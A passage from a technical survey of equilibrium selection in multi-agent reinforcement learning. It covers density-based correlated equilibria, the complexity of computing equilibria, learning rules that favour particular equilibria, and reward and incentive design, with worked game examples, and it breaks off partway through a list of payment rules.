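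This game has exactly one equilibrium in which the players' probabilities depend only on the current state. In it, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Each player is then indifferent, because keeping and sending are both worth 4 to the player on turn. So if the algorithm starts with the correct action values, every regret is zero and every policy satisfies the linear program's conditions. If the game can start in either state and the designer wants as few visits to state 1 as possible, the program's solution is for player 1 always to send and player 2 always to keep. These policies are not an equilibrium, and the next rounds go as follows.

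| Policy (player 1, player 2) | Player 1: keep or send | Player 2: keep or send | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send, keep | 7.75 or 9 | 4 or 4.5 | Send, send |
| Send, send | 1 or 0 | 4.86 or 5.14 | Keep, send |
| Keep, send | 4 or 2.25 | 1 or 0 | Keep, keep |
| Keep, keep | 4 or 9 | 4 or 0 | Send, keep |

The fourth round leads back to the first, so the algorithm cycles forever. After the first round, each player strictly prefers one action, and the density requirement again has no influence.

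Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the problem is more general. For every game of this type, there is a second game with different rewards and a different equilibrium but the same equilibrium action values. Any method that derives a policy from those values alone must therefore fail in at least one of the two games. They recommend looking instead for cyclic equilibria, in which the agents rotate through a fixed sequence of policies and none gains by deviating at any point. Zhang and colleagues restrict policies to depend only on the current state, which rules out such cycles.

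### What the convergence theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the action values of a density-based correlated equilibrium if four assumptions hold. Three are standard for this kind of learning: the agents try every action in every state infinitely often, rewards are bounded, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed ($\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty$ and $\sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$). These three ensure that step 4 finds the right values for the current policy.

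The fourth assumption is much more demanding. In every round $t$, the policy $\pi^t$ from the linear program must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^t}\big[Q_i^t(s,a)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\big[Q_i^t(s,a)\big] \quad \text{for every agent } i, \text{ state } s \text{ and joint policy } \pi'.$$

The policy has to be the best possible for every agent at once, even compared with policies that are not equilibria. No policy in the crossing game satisfies this, because driver 1 does best under Go/Wait and driver 2 under Wait/Go. In the stag hunt, Stag/Stag satisfies it because it gives both hunters their highest payoff.

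The paper does not draw this inference, but if the assumption holds, every joint action that the policy uses has the highest possible value for each agent. The density error can then only break ties between policies that are equally good for everyone. This excludes most of the cases that motivate the method, in which the agents' interests conflict or meeting the requirement reduces their reward.

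Even under the assumption, the theorem is too strong. The hunters who start at home are a counterexample if the algorithm starts with the values for going to the forest and hunting stag. The trip is worth 3.96 to each hunter, compared with 2 at home, so hunter 1 will not follow advice to stay. What the hunters do in the forest doesn't affect how often they go there, so dropping Stag/Stag would not improve the linear program's objective. All four assumptions can hold in every round, and the values then stay as they are, with a density of 0.99 in the forest. But another equilibrium has a density of 0. In it, both hunters would choose Hare in the forest, which makes the trip worth only 0.99, so hunter 1 stays at home.

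The proof sketch shows that the values stop changing and that the final policy satisfies the equilibrium constraints, but it does not compare this policy's density error with that of equilibria that have other action values. It therefore supports the weaker conclusion that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium whose density error is the smallest possible given that equilibrium's action values.

Zhang and colleagues report that the algorithm converged in their experiments without the fourth assumption, and they note that earlier work found the same. One work they cite, *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, has a convergence proof that also restricts the games that may arise during learning. Both of its grid games broke these restrictions, and in one of them learning sometimes failed to converge. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* had already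 given a counterexample to a lemma in an earlier version of that proof and repaired it with stronger assumptions.

A larger test suggests that convergence in a few small games is weak evidence. Zinkevich and colleagues ran several related algorithms on randomly generated games. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the algorithms settled on a single policy. Like density-based policy iteration, these algorithms fix the action values and choose an equilibrium for them. But they update values differently and use no density error, so the 26% doesn't measure how often density-based policy iteration fails.

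### Selection by payoff

Greenwald and Hall (2003), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, had already built a choice among equilibria into such an algorithm. In each state, correlated Q-learning treats the current action values as the payoffs of a one-round game, picks a correlated equilibrium of that game, and uses it to update the values. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2011), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, list four objectives for making the choice:

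- Utilitarian: maximise the sum of the agents' payoffs.
- Egalitarian: maximise the payoff of the agent that gets least.
- Republican: maximise the payoff of the agent that gets most.
- Dictatorial: maximise the payoff of one particular agent.

In the crossing game, the first two rules select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The dictatorial rule selects the pure equilibrium in which the favoured driver always goes, and the republican rule allows either pure equilibrium.

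None of the four rules leads to a crash, but only because crashes lower the drivers' rewards. If two waiting cars blocked an ambulance, the utilitarian rule would still choose the equilibrium in which both cars wait most often. The rules also can't distinguish between equilibria with equal payoffs. One of Zhang and colleagues' test games is a set of fair gambles, each with an expected reward of zero, so no payoff rule could steer the gamblers away from the gamble with the highest stakes.

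A payoff rule can express a safety requirement with the help of an extra agent, so Zhang and colleagues go too far, at least for safety, when they write that other equilibrium notions cannot yet represent density-related properties. The extra agent is a spectator that has no choice of action and loses 1 whenever the game visits a forbidden state. It can't deviate, so the other agents' equilibria stay the same. Its expected loss equals the safety error, and the dictatorial rule in its favour selects a minimum density correlated equilibrium.

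Frequency and fairness are harder to express this way, because correlated Q-learning chooses an equilibrium separately in each state, but the balance of visits depends on all states together. The linear program for density solves for all states at once, which makes it larger but lets visits in one part of the game offset visits in another.

Guarantees are limited for payoff rules too. In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) prove that some variants of correlated Q-learning converge in games where one agent's gain is the other's loss, and in games where all agents have the same interests.

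### Selection by entropy

Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria*, choose the equilibrium that is hardest to predict. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the outcomes, and their rule maximises

$$H(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{1}{\pi(a)}$$

over the correlated equilibria of a one-round game. There is always exactly one solution, because the set of equilibria is convex and entropy is strictly concave. Ortiz and colleagues suggest the rule for agents that want to coordinate while keeping their own behaviour difficult to guess. They prove that no agent can make its own actions less predictable from the others' by changing how it responds to them, if the result must remain an equilibrium.

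They also derive the form of the solution. The probability of each joint action is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \sum_{a_i' \ne a_i} \lambda_{i,a_i,a_i'}\,\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big]\Big)$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff. Each weight $\lambda$ is zero or positive, and it can be positive only if the agent is indifferent between its recommendation and the alternative. For the crossing game, start with probability 1/4 on every outcome. This satisfies the Wait conditions but not the Go conditions, so only the weight for switching from Go to Wait is positive, and by symmetry it has the same value $\lambda$ for both drivers. A driver told to go would lose 1 by waiting if the other waits, and would gain 2 if the other goes. The formula therefore gives these relative probabilities:

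$$\text{Wait/Wait}: 1, \qquad \text{each one-sided outcome}: e^{\lambda}, \qquad \text{Go/Go}: e^{-4\lambda}$$

For a driver to be indifferent, a one-sided outcome must be twice as likely as a crash, so $e^{5\lambda} = 2$. The drivers then crash in 15% of encounters, compared with 11% when they randomise independently. In the chicken game that Ziebart and colleagues use, which has slightly different payoffs, the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives each of the four outcomes, including the crash, probability 1/4.

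Ziebart and colleagues extend the rule to Markov games with a fixed number of rounds. They maximise the uncertainty about each joint action given only the states and actions seen so far, and calculate the policy backwards from the last round. They aim to predict what agents will do when an observer knows only that the agents follow some correlated equilibrium. In 100 random games with three agents, they used this equilibrium and six payoff-based ones, each to predict the actions of the others. The average loss was 1.97 for the entropy rule and between 2.52 and 2.83 for the other six, even after excluding actions to which those six gave zero probability.

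Spreading probability over every possible action is useful to an observer who doesn't know which equilibrium the agents follow, but not to a designer who wants to keep them out of a particular state, because entropy does not distinguish between outcomes.

| Rule | Wait/Wait | Wait/Go | Go/Wait | Go/Go | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian or egalitarian | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 5.25, 5.25 |
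| Dictatorial, for driver 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7, 2 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 4.22, 4.22 |
| Fewest crashes, then highest entropy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 5, 5 |
| Fewest crashes, then highest total | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 5.25, 5.25 |

When density leaves several equilibria tied, the older rules can choose among them, as the last two rows show. Among the equilibria without crashes, the one with the highest entropy is the device from Aumann's example. Step 2 of the density algorithm could use the same two-stage choice. After the first linear program finds the smallest density error, a second program would keep the error at that level and maximise total payoff or entropy. With the action values fixed, the second program is linear for total payoff and convex for entropy, so it is still practical to solve. The result would still depend on the starting values, because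 both programs consider only policies that are consistent with the current ones.

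## Computing the chosen equilibrium and getting agents to play it

Density-based policy iteration can converge to the wrong equilibrium, or fail to converge, depending on its initial values. A better algorithm would remove only part of the difficulty, because choosing the best equilibrium of a game is often much harder than finding any equilibrium, and in Markov games even finding one can be hard. The agents must also end up playing the equilibrium the designer chose.

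### Finding any equilibrium and finding the best one

In a one-shot game, a single linear program finds the correlated equilibrium with the smallest error, but the program grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and thirty have over a billion.

A Nash equilibrium also requires the agents to choose independently, which is not a linear condition. Suppose two drones each pick one of $n$ meeting points and get a reward of 1 if they pick the same one. For every non-empty set of points, there is a Nash equilibrium in which both drones choose uniformly at random from that set. That makes $2^n - 1$ equilibria, or over a million for 20 points. The best ones are obvious in this game, but not in general. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium that gives each player at least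 a certain payoff. Conitzer and Sandholm later proved similar results for other properties, including a minimum total payoff.

Finding just any Nash equilibrium is a different kind of problem, because one always exists. It belongs to PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Even in one-shot games with two players, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in this class.

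### Policies that depend only on the current state

In a Markov game, correlation no longer makes the problem easy. Density-based policy iteration searches for a stationary policy, one that uses the same probabilities whenever the game returns to a state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved that finding a stationary correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even if the equilibrium is coarse, meaning that each agent only has to prefer following the device's advice to ignoring it, and must decide before hearing any.

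Their proof uses games in which only one agent acts in each state. A recommendation then reveals nothing about what others are doing at that moment, so the correlated equilibria are effectively Nash equilibria and just as hard to find. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can be hard even when correlation makes a difference. In its games, both players affect the rewards, but one player controls every transition between states. The problem is still PPAD-hard with two players and two actions each. If the equilibrium conditions must hold in every state, it remains PPAD-hard even when the agents tolerate a small fixed loss.

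A density-based correlated equilibrium is a stationary correlated equilibrium with an additional property, so any algorithm that found one quickly in every game would also solve these PPAD-hard problems quickly. An algorithm can still do well in a few small games, but a general guarantee of fast convergence would be very surprising.

Choosing the best stationary equilibrium is harder still. In *Value-Set Iteration*, Gan and Majumdar (2025) study a coordinator that recommends actions and has its own reward. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to get close to the coordinator's best stationary equilibrium. This holds even with two agents, at most four actions per player and three rounds, and even if the equilibrium may leave agents a small incentive to disobey.

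The difference in difficulty between finding an equilibrium and choosing the best one is clearest for policies that also depend on the time step. If the number of rounds is fixed, backward induction easily finds an equilibrium by picking a correlated equilibrium for the last round, using its payoffs to pick one for the round before, and so on. But the best choice in a late round depends on what it allows in earlier rounds, and Gan and Majumdar's hardness result covers these policies too.

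| What the joint policy can depend on | Finding one correlated equilibrium | Finding the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one-shot game) | Linear program | Linear program |
| Current state | PPAD-hard | NP-hard, even approximately |
| Current state and time | Backward induction | NP-hard, even approximately |
| Whole history | Backward induction | Polynomial time for a fixed number of agents, approximately |

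### Equal action values, different equilibria

Algorithms that alternate between values and policies also face the problem that Zinkevich and colleagues identified: two games can share their equilibrium action values but not their equilibrium. Adding 0.25 to four of the eight rewards in their keep-or-send game produces such a pair (player 1's number comes first):

| | Original rewards | Changed rewards | Action values in both games |
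|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
| State 1, send | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| State 2, keep | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| State 2, send | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |

In the changed game, both players send with probability 1/2, instead of 2/3 and 5/12. If the game is equally likely to start in either state, the density of state 1 is 1.65 in the original game and 2 in the changed game, out of a total of 4. The fairness error between the two states is therefore 0.71 in the original game and 0 in the changed game.

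Even with the correct action values, density-based policy iteration solves the same linear program in both games, so more accurate value estimates would not help.

Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that storing state values alongside action values might be enough to recover the equilibrium policy, though they knew of no algorithm that stored both. It would work in this example. If player 2 sends with probability $q$, state 2 is worth $7 - 4q$ to player 1. That value is 5.33 in the original game and 5 in the changed one, which gives the correct $q$ in each case.

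Another option is to let the policy change over time in a repeating cycle. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that, under the utilitarian selection rule, value iteration never converges to the stationary equilibrium of such a game from any starting values, but always leads to a cyclic equilibrium. In their random games with simultaneous moves, value iteration with the same rule reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. However, the method doesn't let a designer choose which cycle it reaches.

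### Promises about later rounds

Letting policies depend on the whole history adds equilibria and makes the best one easier to compute. Suppose the two drivers from the crossing game meet every round, remember the last round, and have a discount factor of 0.99. Their policy is to wait. If one goes while the other waits, both go in the next round and crash, and then they return to waiting.

Waiting forever is worth 600 to each driver. A driver that goes alone gets 7 now, then the crash, and then waits, for a total of 595. A driver that refuses to take part in the crash gets 2 and faces the crash one round later, for a total of 590, while taking part is worth 594. Neither driver gains by deviating, so Wait/Wait can happen in every round instead of only half the time, as in the one-shot game.

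The drivers never crash if both obey, so the density of crashes is 0. But if one of them goes by mistake in one round out of 100, about one round in 100 ends in a crash. State density measures only what happens when everyone follows the policy, so a designer who allows memory may also want to restrict the threats.

There are far too many histories to list what the policy does after each one. Gan and Majumdar's device instead remembers the current state $s$ and a promise $v$, which gives the expected discounted reward that it owes each player. In each round it chooses probabilities $\bar\pi(a)$ for the joint actions and new promises $w$ such that

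$$v = \sum_a \bar\pi(a)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(a,a,s')\Big]$$

Here $w(a,b,s')$ is the promise after the device recommends $a$, the agents play $b$ and the game moves to $s'$. Given the promises, no agent may gain by disobeying its recommendation in this round. Each promise must also be achievable in some equilibrium from $s'$ onwards. At the crossing, $v$ is 600 for each driver. The new promise is also 600 each if both wait, and 594 each if one driver goes alone.

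### Tracking every achievable payoff

The last condition is circular, because the promised payoffs that a device can deliver in one state depend on those it can deliver in the others. Murray and Gordon (2007) handle this by starting with a set for each state that is large enough to contain every conceivable combination of payoffs. Their method then repeatedly removes the combinations that the current sets cannot support, until only achievable ones remain.

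The computation must start with sets that are too large. Gan and Majumdar give the example of a game that continues only while both players cooperate. With a discount factor of 2/3, cooperating forever is an equilibrium worth 3 to each player. If the sets initially contain only the payoff (0, 0), cooperation never appears in them. Cutting the game off after a fixed number of rounds also rules out cooperation, because both players defect in the last round, so they also defect in the one before, and so on back to the start.

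Mac Dermed and Isbell, in *Solving Stochastic Games*, illustrate the payoff sets with a "breakup game". Two players take turns to pass or exit. If player 1 exits, the payoffs are 1 and −2. If player 2 exits, they are 2 and −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the achievable payoffs at player 1's first turn form a triangle with these corners:

- (1, −2): player 1 exits immediately.
- (1.8, −0.9): player 1 passes and player 2 exits. Player 2 would prefer to pass, but player 1 would then exit, which costs player 2 more.
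- (1, −0.5): player 1 keeps passing, and at each of player 2's turns a device tells it to exit with probability 0.19. Player 1 is just willing to pass, because exiting is also worth 1.

The exact method may never finish, and the sets may need more and more corners. Mac Dermed and Isbell limit the number of corners, always round outwards, and stop once no set shrinks by more than a chosen tolerance. By disobeying, an agent could then gain up to the tolerance divided by $1 - \gamma$, which is 100 times the tolerance at a discount factor of 0.99. In tests, their method ran orders of magnitude faster than its worst-case bound suggests.

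Gan and Majumdar argue that this line of work lacked proofs of its main claims, and they supply proofs for their own version. Their method comes within $\epsilon$ of the coordinator's best result in any exact equilibrium, while agents can gain at most $\delta$ by disobeying. For $n$ agents, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in $(1/(\epsilon\delta(1-\gamma)))^{n+1}$. With two agents, a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.01$, this expression equals $10^{18}$, so the guarantee does not show that the method is practical at this precision.

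The tolerance $\delta$ is hard to avoid. Gan and Majumdar construct a game in which two agents each cooperate only if promised at least a certain irrational amount, and the two amounts add up to exactly the amount available. The best equilibrium gives the coordinator the highest possible value, but any equilibrium with only rational probabilities gives it the lowest.

### Adding visits to the payoff sets

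The sets used by Murray and Gordon, and by Mac Dermed and Isbell, contain only the agents' payoffs, which may give no information about which states the agents visit. For example, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested density-based selection on fair gambles, where the payoff set is a single point whatever the stakes.

The coordinator in Gan and Majumdar's model is a simple solution, because its reward can depend on the state in any way. For safety, it can replace the spectator that loses 1 for each visit to a forbidden state. The older methods could also include such a spectator, but this would add a dimension.

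Gan and Majumdar do not discuss density requirements, but their model can also handle frequency and fairness without any change. For fairness, the coordinator gains 1 for each visit to $S_1$ and loses 1 for each visit to $S_2$, so its value is the difference between the two densities. The achievable sets are convex, so the achievable differences form an interval, and the designer can pick the one closest to zero. For frequency, the coordinator gains 1 for each visit to $S^*$, and the designer picks the value closest to the target.

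Equilibria that use memory can achieve a smaller error than any stationary equilibrium. But the error is measured on expected visits, so single runs can still be as unbalanced as under Repeat.

### Signals that carry out the plan

A device that recommends actions in every round can carry out a correlated equilibrium directly, sometimes without observing the game. Solan (2000), in *Rationality and Extensive Form Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, studies a device whose signals can depend on its earlier signals but not on what the players do. He proves that letting the players communicate with each other or with the device adds no new equilibrium payoffs. The theorem covers only payoffs, so communication might still make different state densities possible.

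A single shared signal at the start is sometimes enough. Farina and colleagues point out that no-regret learning is efficient in games where one player controls all transitions. Each agent keeps adjusting until no fixed policy would have done noticeably better in hindsight. This produces a coarse correlated equilibrium in which one random draw selects a stationary policy for every agent. This avoids the hardness result, but the draw governs the entire run, so a designer who cares about fairness in each run would have the same problem as with Repeat.

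### Learning rules that favour one equilibrium

Without a device, the choice of equilibrium depends on how the agents learn. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its action, picking $a_i$ with probability proportional to $\epsilon^{-r_i(a_i, a_{-i})}$, with $0 < \epsilon < 1$. The smaller $\epsilon$ is, the more likely the agent is to pick its best response.

In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, −10, 3 and 1, a hunter that leaves Stag/Stag by mistake loses 1, while one that leaves Hare/Hare loses 11. Mistakes therefore end Stag/Stag much more often. In the long run, at $\epsilon = 1/2$, the hunters spend 99.8% of the time at Hare/Hare and 0.1% at Stag/Stag.

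A rule that Marden and colleagues published in 2014 instead favours the joint action with the highest total reward. It scales rewards to between 0 and 1 and gives each agent a mood, either content or discontent. A content agent almost always repeats its action, and a discontent one acts at random. When the joint action changes, agent $i$ receives reward $r_i$ and becomes content with probability $\epsilon^{1-r_i}$. All $n$ agents therefore become content together with probability $\epsilon^{\,n - \text{total reward}}$, which increases with the total reward.

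*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends such rules to Markov games with a fixed number of rounds. The agents apply the rule separately in each state and round, using learned action values in place of rewards. These values settle from the last round backwards, which avoids the cycles in the keep-or-send game. In a two-stage stag hunt, two hunters get 3.75 each if both choose Stag twice, and 1 each if both choose Hare. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning concentrated on Hare, while Marden and colleagues' rule concentrated on Stag. The theory covers only the long run and gives no rate of convergence. Each agent must also observe the others' actions.

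The outcome with the highest total need not be an equilibrium. At the crossing, Marden and colleagues' rule would favour Wait/Wait, where each driver could gain by going instead. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues also cover a rule that considers only pure Nash equilibria, but the pure equilibria at the crossing have equal totals.

Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, let the designer specify the objective. It is a weighted sum of increasing functions of the agents' payoffs, such as their total or the sum of their logarithms. In the simpler version of the method:

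1. The agents try out pure stationary policies at random.
2. Each agent checks whether it could gain more than its own tolerance by switching. If so, it broadcasts a 0.
3. Otherwise, it broadcasts a 1 with a probability that rises with its contribution to the objective.
4. After the exploration phase, the agents commit to the joint policy that most often received a 1 from everyone.

For an acceptable joint policy, the probability that all agents approve it by broadcasting a 1 is $\xi^{\,C - \mathrm{SW}}$, where $\mathrm{SW}$ is the designer's objective, $C$ is a constant and $\xi$ is between 0 and 1. In the stag hunt with $\xi = 1/2$ and total payoff as the objective, Stag/Stag gets unanimous approval 64 times as often as Hare/Hare. The tolerance also affects which joint policy is approved most often. In the crossing game, a tolerance of 1 makes Wait/Wait acceptable, and it then gets unanimous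 approval eight times as often as either pure equilibrium.

The objective does not include state visits, but a monitor that observes the states could add its own bit and broadcast a 1 less often when the density error is larger. Kiremitci and colleagues do not consider this extension. Exploration would still take a long time, since two agents with two actions each and ten states have over a million joint policies. As in the keep-or-send game, there may also be no pure equilibrium unless the tolerances are large enough.

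*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) analyses a rule that favours the worst-off player. Each player tests its beliefs about the others against what it observes, and revises them if they fail. Even if they pass, it sometimes tries new ones, more often when its payoff is lower. In the long run, this selects approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest payoff, or a transformed version of it if the designer wants to favour certain players.

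Fairness between players can conflict with other requirements. Of the three Nash equilibria at the crossing, this criterion favours independent randomising, the only one in which the drivers can crash. Wang and Wu also apply the rule to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe the market accurately enough, even the least profitable firm earns more than in the one-shot equilibrium. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to monopoly profits. The buyers are not players, so their losses do not affect which equilibrium is selected.

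Gradient-based learners can also influence each other's learning. Shcherbinin and colleagues add a correction to each agent's policy gradient that accounts for how its current behaviour will affect what the others learn. In a stag hunt, the share of starting points on a grid that led to cooperation rose from 27.0% to 42.6%. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it rose from 8% to between 32% and 37%.

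The correction also changes where learning converges, so it has to fade out for the agents to end at an equilibrium of the original game. Fading it out made little difference in the stag hunt, where 42.5% of runs succeeded, compared with 41.25% when the correction stayed on. The designer's criterion only determines which runs count as successes and doesn't affect the updates, so the method helps only if the correction happens to push learning towards the equilibrium the designer wants.

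## Changing the rewards

A designer who controls the agents' rewards doesn't have to rely on the learning rule to favour the right equilibrium. In its simplest form, reward modification subtracts a penalty $p$ from every agent's reward each time the game visits a state in the undesired set $S^*$. Agent $i$'s expected discounted total then becomes

$$U_i(\pi) - p \sum_{s \in S^*} \rho^{\pi}(s),$$

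the original total minus $p$ times the safety error. In density-based selection, the safety error only ranks the equilibria. Here it enters each agent's own calculation, so a penalty can remove equilibria from the game and create new ones.

### Penalties at the crossing

Each outcome of the crossing game again has its own state, and we ignore the discount factor. Suppose the designer wants both drivers to wait and penalises both by $p$ whenever exactly one of them goes.

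| | Driver 2 waits | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 waits | 6, 6 | $2-p$, $7-p$ |
| Driver 1 goes | $7-p$, $2-p$ | 0, 0 |

If $p$ is between 1 and 2, waiting is better whatever the other driver does, and Wait/Wait is the only equilibrium. It is an equilibrium only of the changed game, because under the original payoffs each driver would still gain 1 by going.

Raising the penalty above 2 makes Go/Go an equilibrium as well, because a driver who expects the other to go then prefers crashing (0) to waiting ($2-p$). At $p = 3$ the crossing is a stag hunt, with Wait corresponding to Stag. If two policy-gradient learners both start with a probability of waiting below 1/3, they end up crashing every time.

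Penalising the crash itself seems safer, but crashes can still happen if the drivers randomise independently. Suppose the penalty is $p$ and each driver goes with probability $q$. A driver is indifferent between yielding and going when $6(1-q) + 2q = 7(1-q) - pq$, which gives $q = 1/(3+p)$. The probability of a crash is therefore $1/(3+p)^2$, which falls as the penalty rises but never reaches zero.

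| Crash penalty | Crashes with independent randomising | Crashes in the worst correlated equilibrium | Most Wait/Wait in any correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 20% | 50% |
| 7 | 1% | 5.3% | 82% |
| 97 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 98% |

The original game already has equilibria without crashes, and all of them survive the penalty. The penalty also creates new ones, as the last column shows. At $p = 7$, a device can tell both drivers to wait 82% of the time and never cause a crash. A driver told to wait knows that the other waits with probability 0.9, so under the original payoffs the driver would gain 0.7 by going.

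A fixed penalty is also a poor fit for frequency and fairness requirements, which call for penalties that depend on total visitation.

### Whose rewards count

Wait/Wait is not an equilibrium of the original game. This matters if the agents still act on the original payoffs, as human drivers might when nobody collects the fine, or as agents might when they continue to learn after the designer has withdrawn the penalty. It doesn't matter to a company that trains its own warehouse robots, because the robots learn only from the modified rewards. The company only has to set $p$ according to how much reward it will give up to avoid a visit.

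*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes this second case as mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to produce desired behaviour. The reward function corresponds to the payment rule. Reward hacking, where an agent earns reward without doing what the designer intended, corresponds to a mechanism that fails to give participants an incentive to be honest.

A road toll is an intermediate case. Drivers keep their own preferences, but the toll changes the game they play for as long as somebody collects it. Charging a toll requires authority over the payoffs. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) points out that an ordinary participant doesn't have this authority, so it studies whether one player can steer the others through its own moves in a fixed game.

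### The cheapest change that leaves one equilibrium

The high penalty at the crossing shows that making the wanted policy an equilibrium is not enough, since other equilibria may appear beside it. In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) require the target to be the only equilibrium, so that players find it whatever method they use. They study two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Among all reward tables that make the target the only equilibrium, they look for the one closest to the original.

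In a one-round game, let $R$ hold player 1's rewards and let $v$ be the value, player 1's expected reward at the target. The target is the unique equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- Against the other player's target policy, every action that a player's own target policy uses gives the same expected reward.
- Every other action is strictly worse.
- The matrix $\begin{bmatrix} R_{IJ} & -\mathbf{1} \\ \mathbf{1}^{\top} & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ is invertible, where $R_{IJ}$ keeps only the rows and columns of actions that the target uses.

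The third condition excludes games such as the one where every reward is zero. Any policy meets the first condition in that game, but every other policy is also an equilibrium.

In two-finger Morra, for example, each player shows one or two fingers. Player 1 wins the total number of fingers if it is even and pays that amount if it is odd.

| | Player 2: one | Player 2: two |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: one | 2 | −3 |
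| Player 1: two | −3 | 4 |

At the equilibrium, both players show one finger with probability 7/12, and player 1 loses 1/12 per round on average. Suppose a designer wants a fair game in which both players show one and two fingers equally often. The four entries must then be $k, -k, -k, k$. The closest such table has $k = 3$, so the designer raises the 2 to 3 and lowers the 4 to 3.

Wu and colleagues prove that a suitable reward table exists if and only if both players' target policies use the same number of actions and the designer accepts some value strictly within the limits on rewards. Their algorithm drops the invertibility condition, which is not convex, and solves the rest as a convex problem with linear constraints. It then adds a small random perturbation, which makes the matrix invertible with probability 1. They extend the method to Markov games with a fixed number of rounds.

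The modification does not change the transition probabilities, so the target policy determines the state densities in advance. A designer could therefore first search for a policy with a small density error, then change the rewards to make it the equilibrium. But the crossing is not a zero-sum game, and the target must be a pair of independent policies, which rules out a traffic light. The paper acknowledges that the method is equally useful to an attacker.

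### Incentives for a target distribution

Often the designer knows which pattern of states it wants but not which policies would produce it. Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, give the example of a firm whose self-employed taxi drivers cluster in some districts while customers wait in others. The firm adds an incentive $\Theta_w(s, a)$ to the drivers' rewards, where $w$ is a list of adjustable numbers such as bonuses by time and place. It wants to minimise

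$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(D_t \,\|\, D_t^*) + \lambda \cdot (\text{total incentives paid}),$$

where $D_t$ is the distribution of taxis over districts at time $t$ and $D_t^*$ is the distribution of customers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, D^*) = \sum_x D(x) \ln \frac{D(x)}{D^*(x)}$, is zero only when the two match. With customers split evenly between two districts, it is 0.19 if the taxis split 80 to 20 and 0.02 if they split 60 to 40.

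The firm can't compute $D_t$ directly from $w$, because the drivers respond to the incentives and to each other. The method therefore works in two layers. Simulated agents learn an equilibrium under the current incentives, and the designer scores the result. An optimiser then uses the scores so far to choose the next $w$.

The theory covers Markov potential games, in which, whenever one agent alone switches policy, a single function $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. In the crossing game, $\Phi$ is 0 for Wait/Wait, 1 for each one-sided outcome and −1 for a crash. Adding the same amount to every agent's reward adds that amount to $\Phi$, so a penalty of 3 on one-sided outcomes lowers their $\Phi$ to −2 and leaves two peaks, at Wait/Wait and at the crash. Mguni and colleagues prove that good incentives exist and that their search converges to them, but when there are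 two peaks, the designer also needs the real agents to reach the same peak as the simulated agents. Their experiments use a logistics problem with 2,000 simulated agents and a model of traffic in part of London.

Several papers from 2026 continue this line. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* trains one designer for a whole class of one-shot games instead of repeating the search for each game. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* considers agents that jointly move a linear system, and a planner that prefers states closer to a target. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, Yan, Ye and colleagues also require that the incentives balance the budget and that each agent benefit from taking part, so the target state must be one that these conditions allow.

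### Payments that fade away

A toll or bonus of this kind may have to continue forever, but the designer can do much better if the target is already an equilibrium of the original game. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study a mediator that watches agents play a game repeatedly and pays them after each round. They assume only that the agents are no-regret learners, whose average regret, with payments counted as part of their rewards, shrinks to zero.

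In a one-shot game with a pure target equilibrium, the payment rule has three cases:

- An agent that plays its part of the target gets a small bonus $\alpha$ if everyone else does too.
- It gets $\alpha$ plus a compensation $C$, equal to the range of the payoffs, if it plays its part and somebody else does not.
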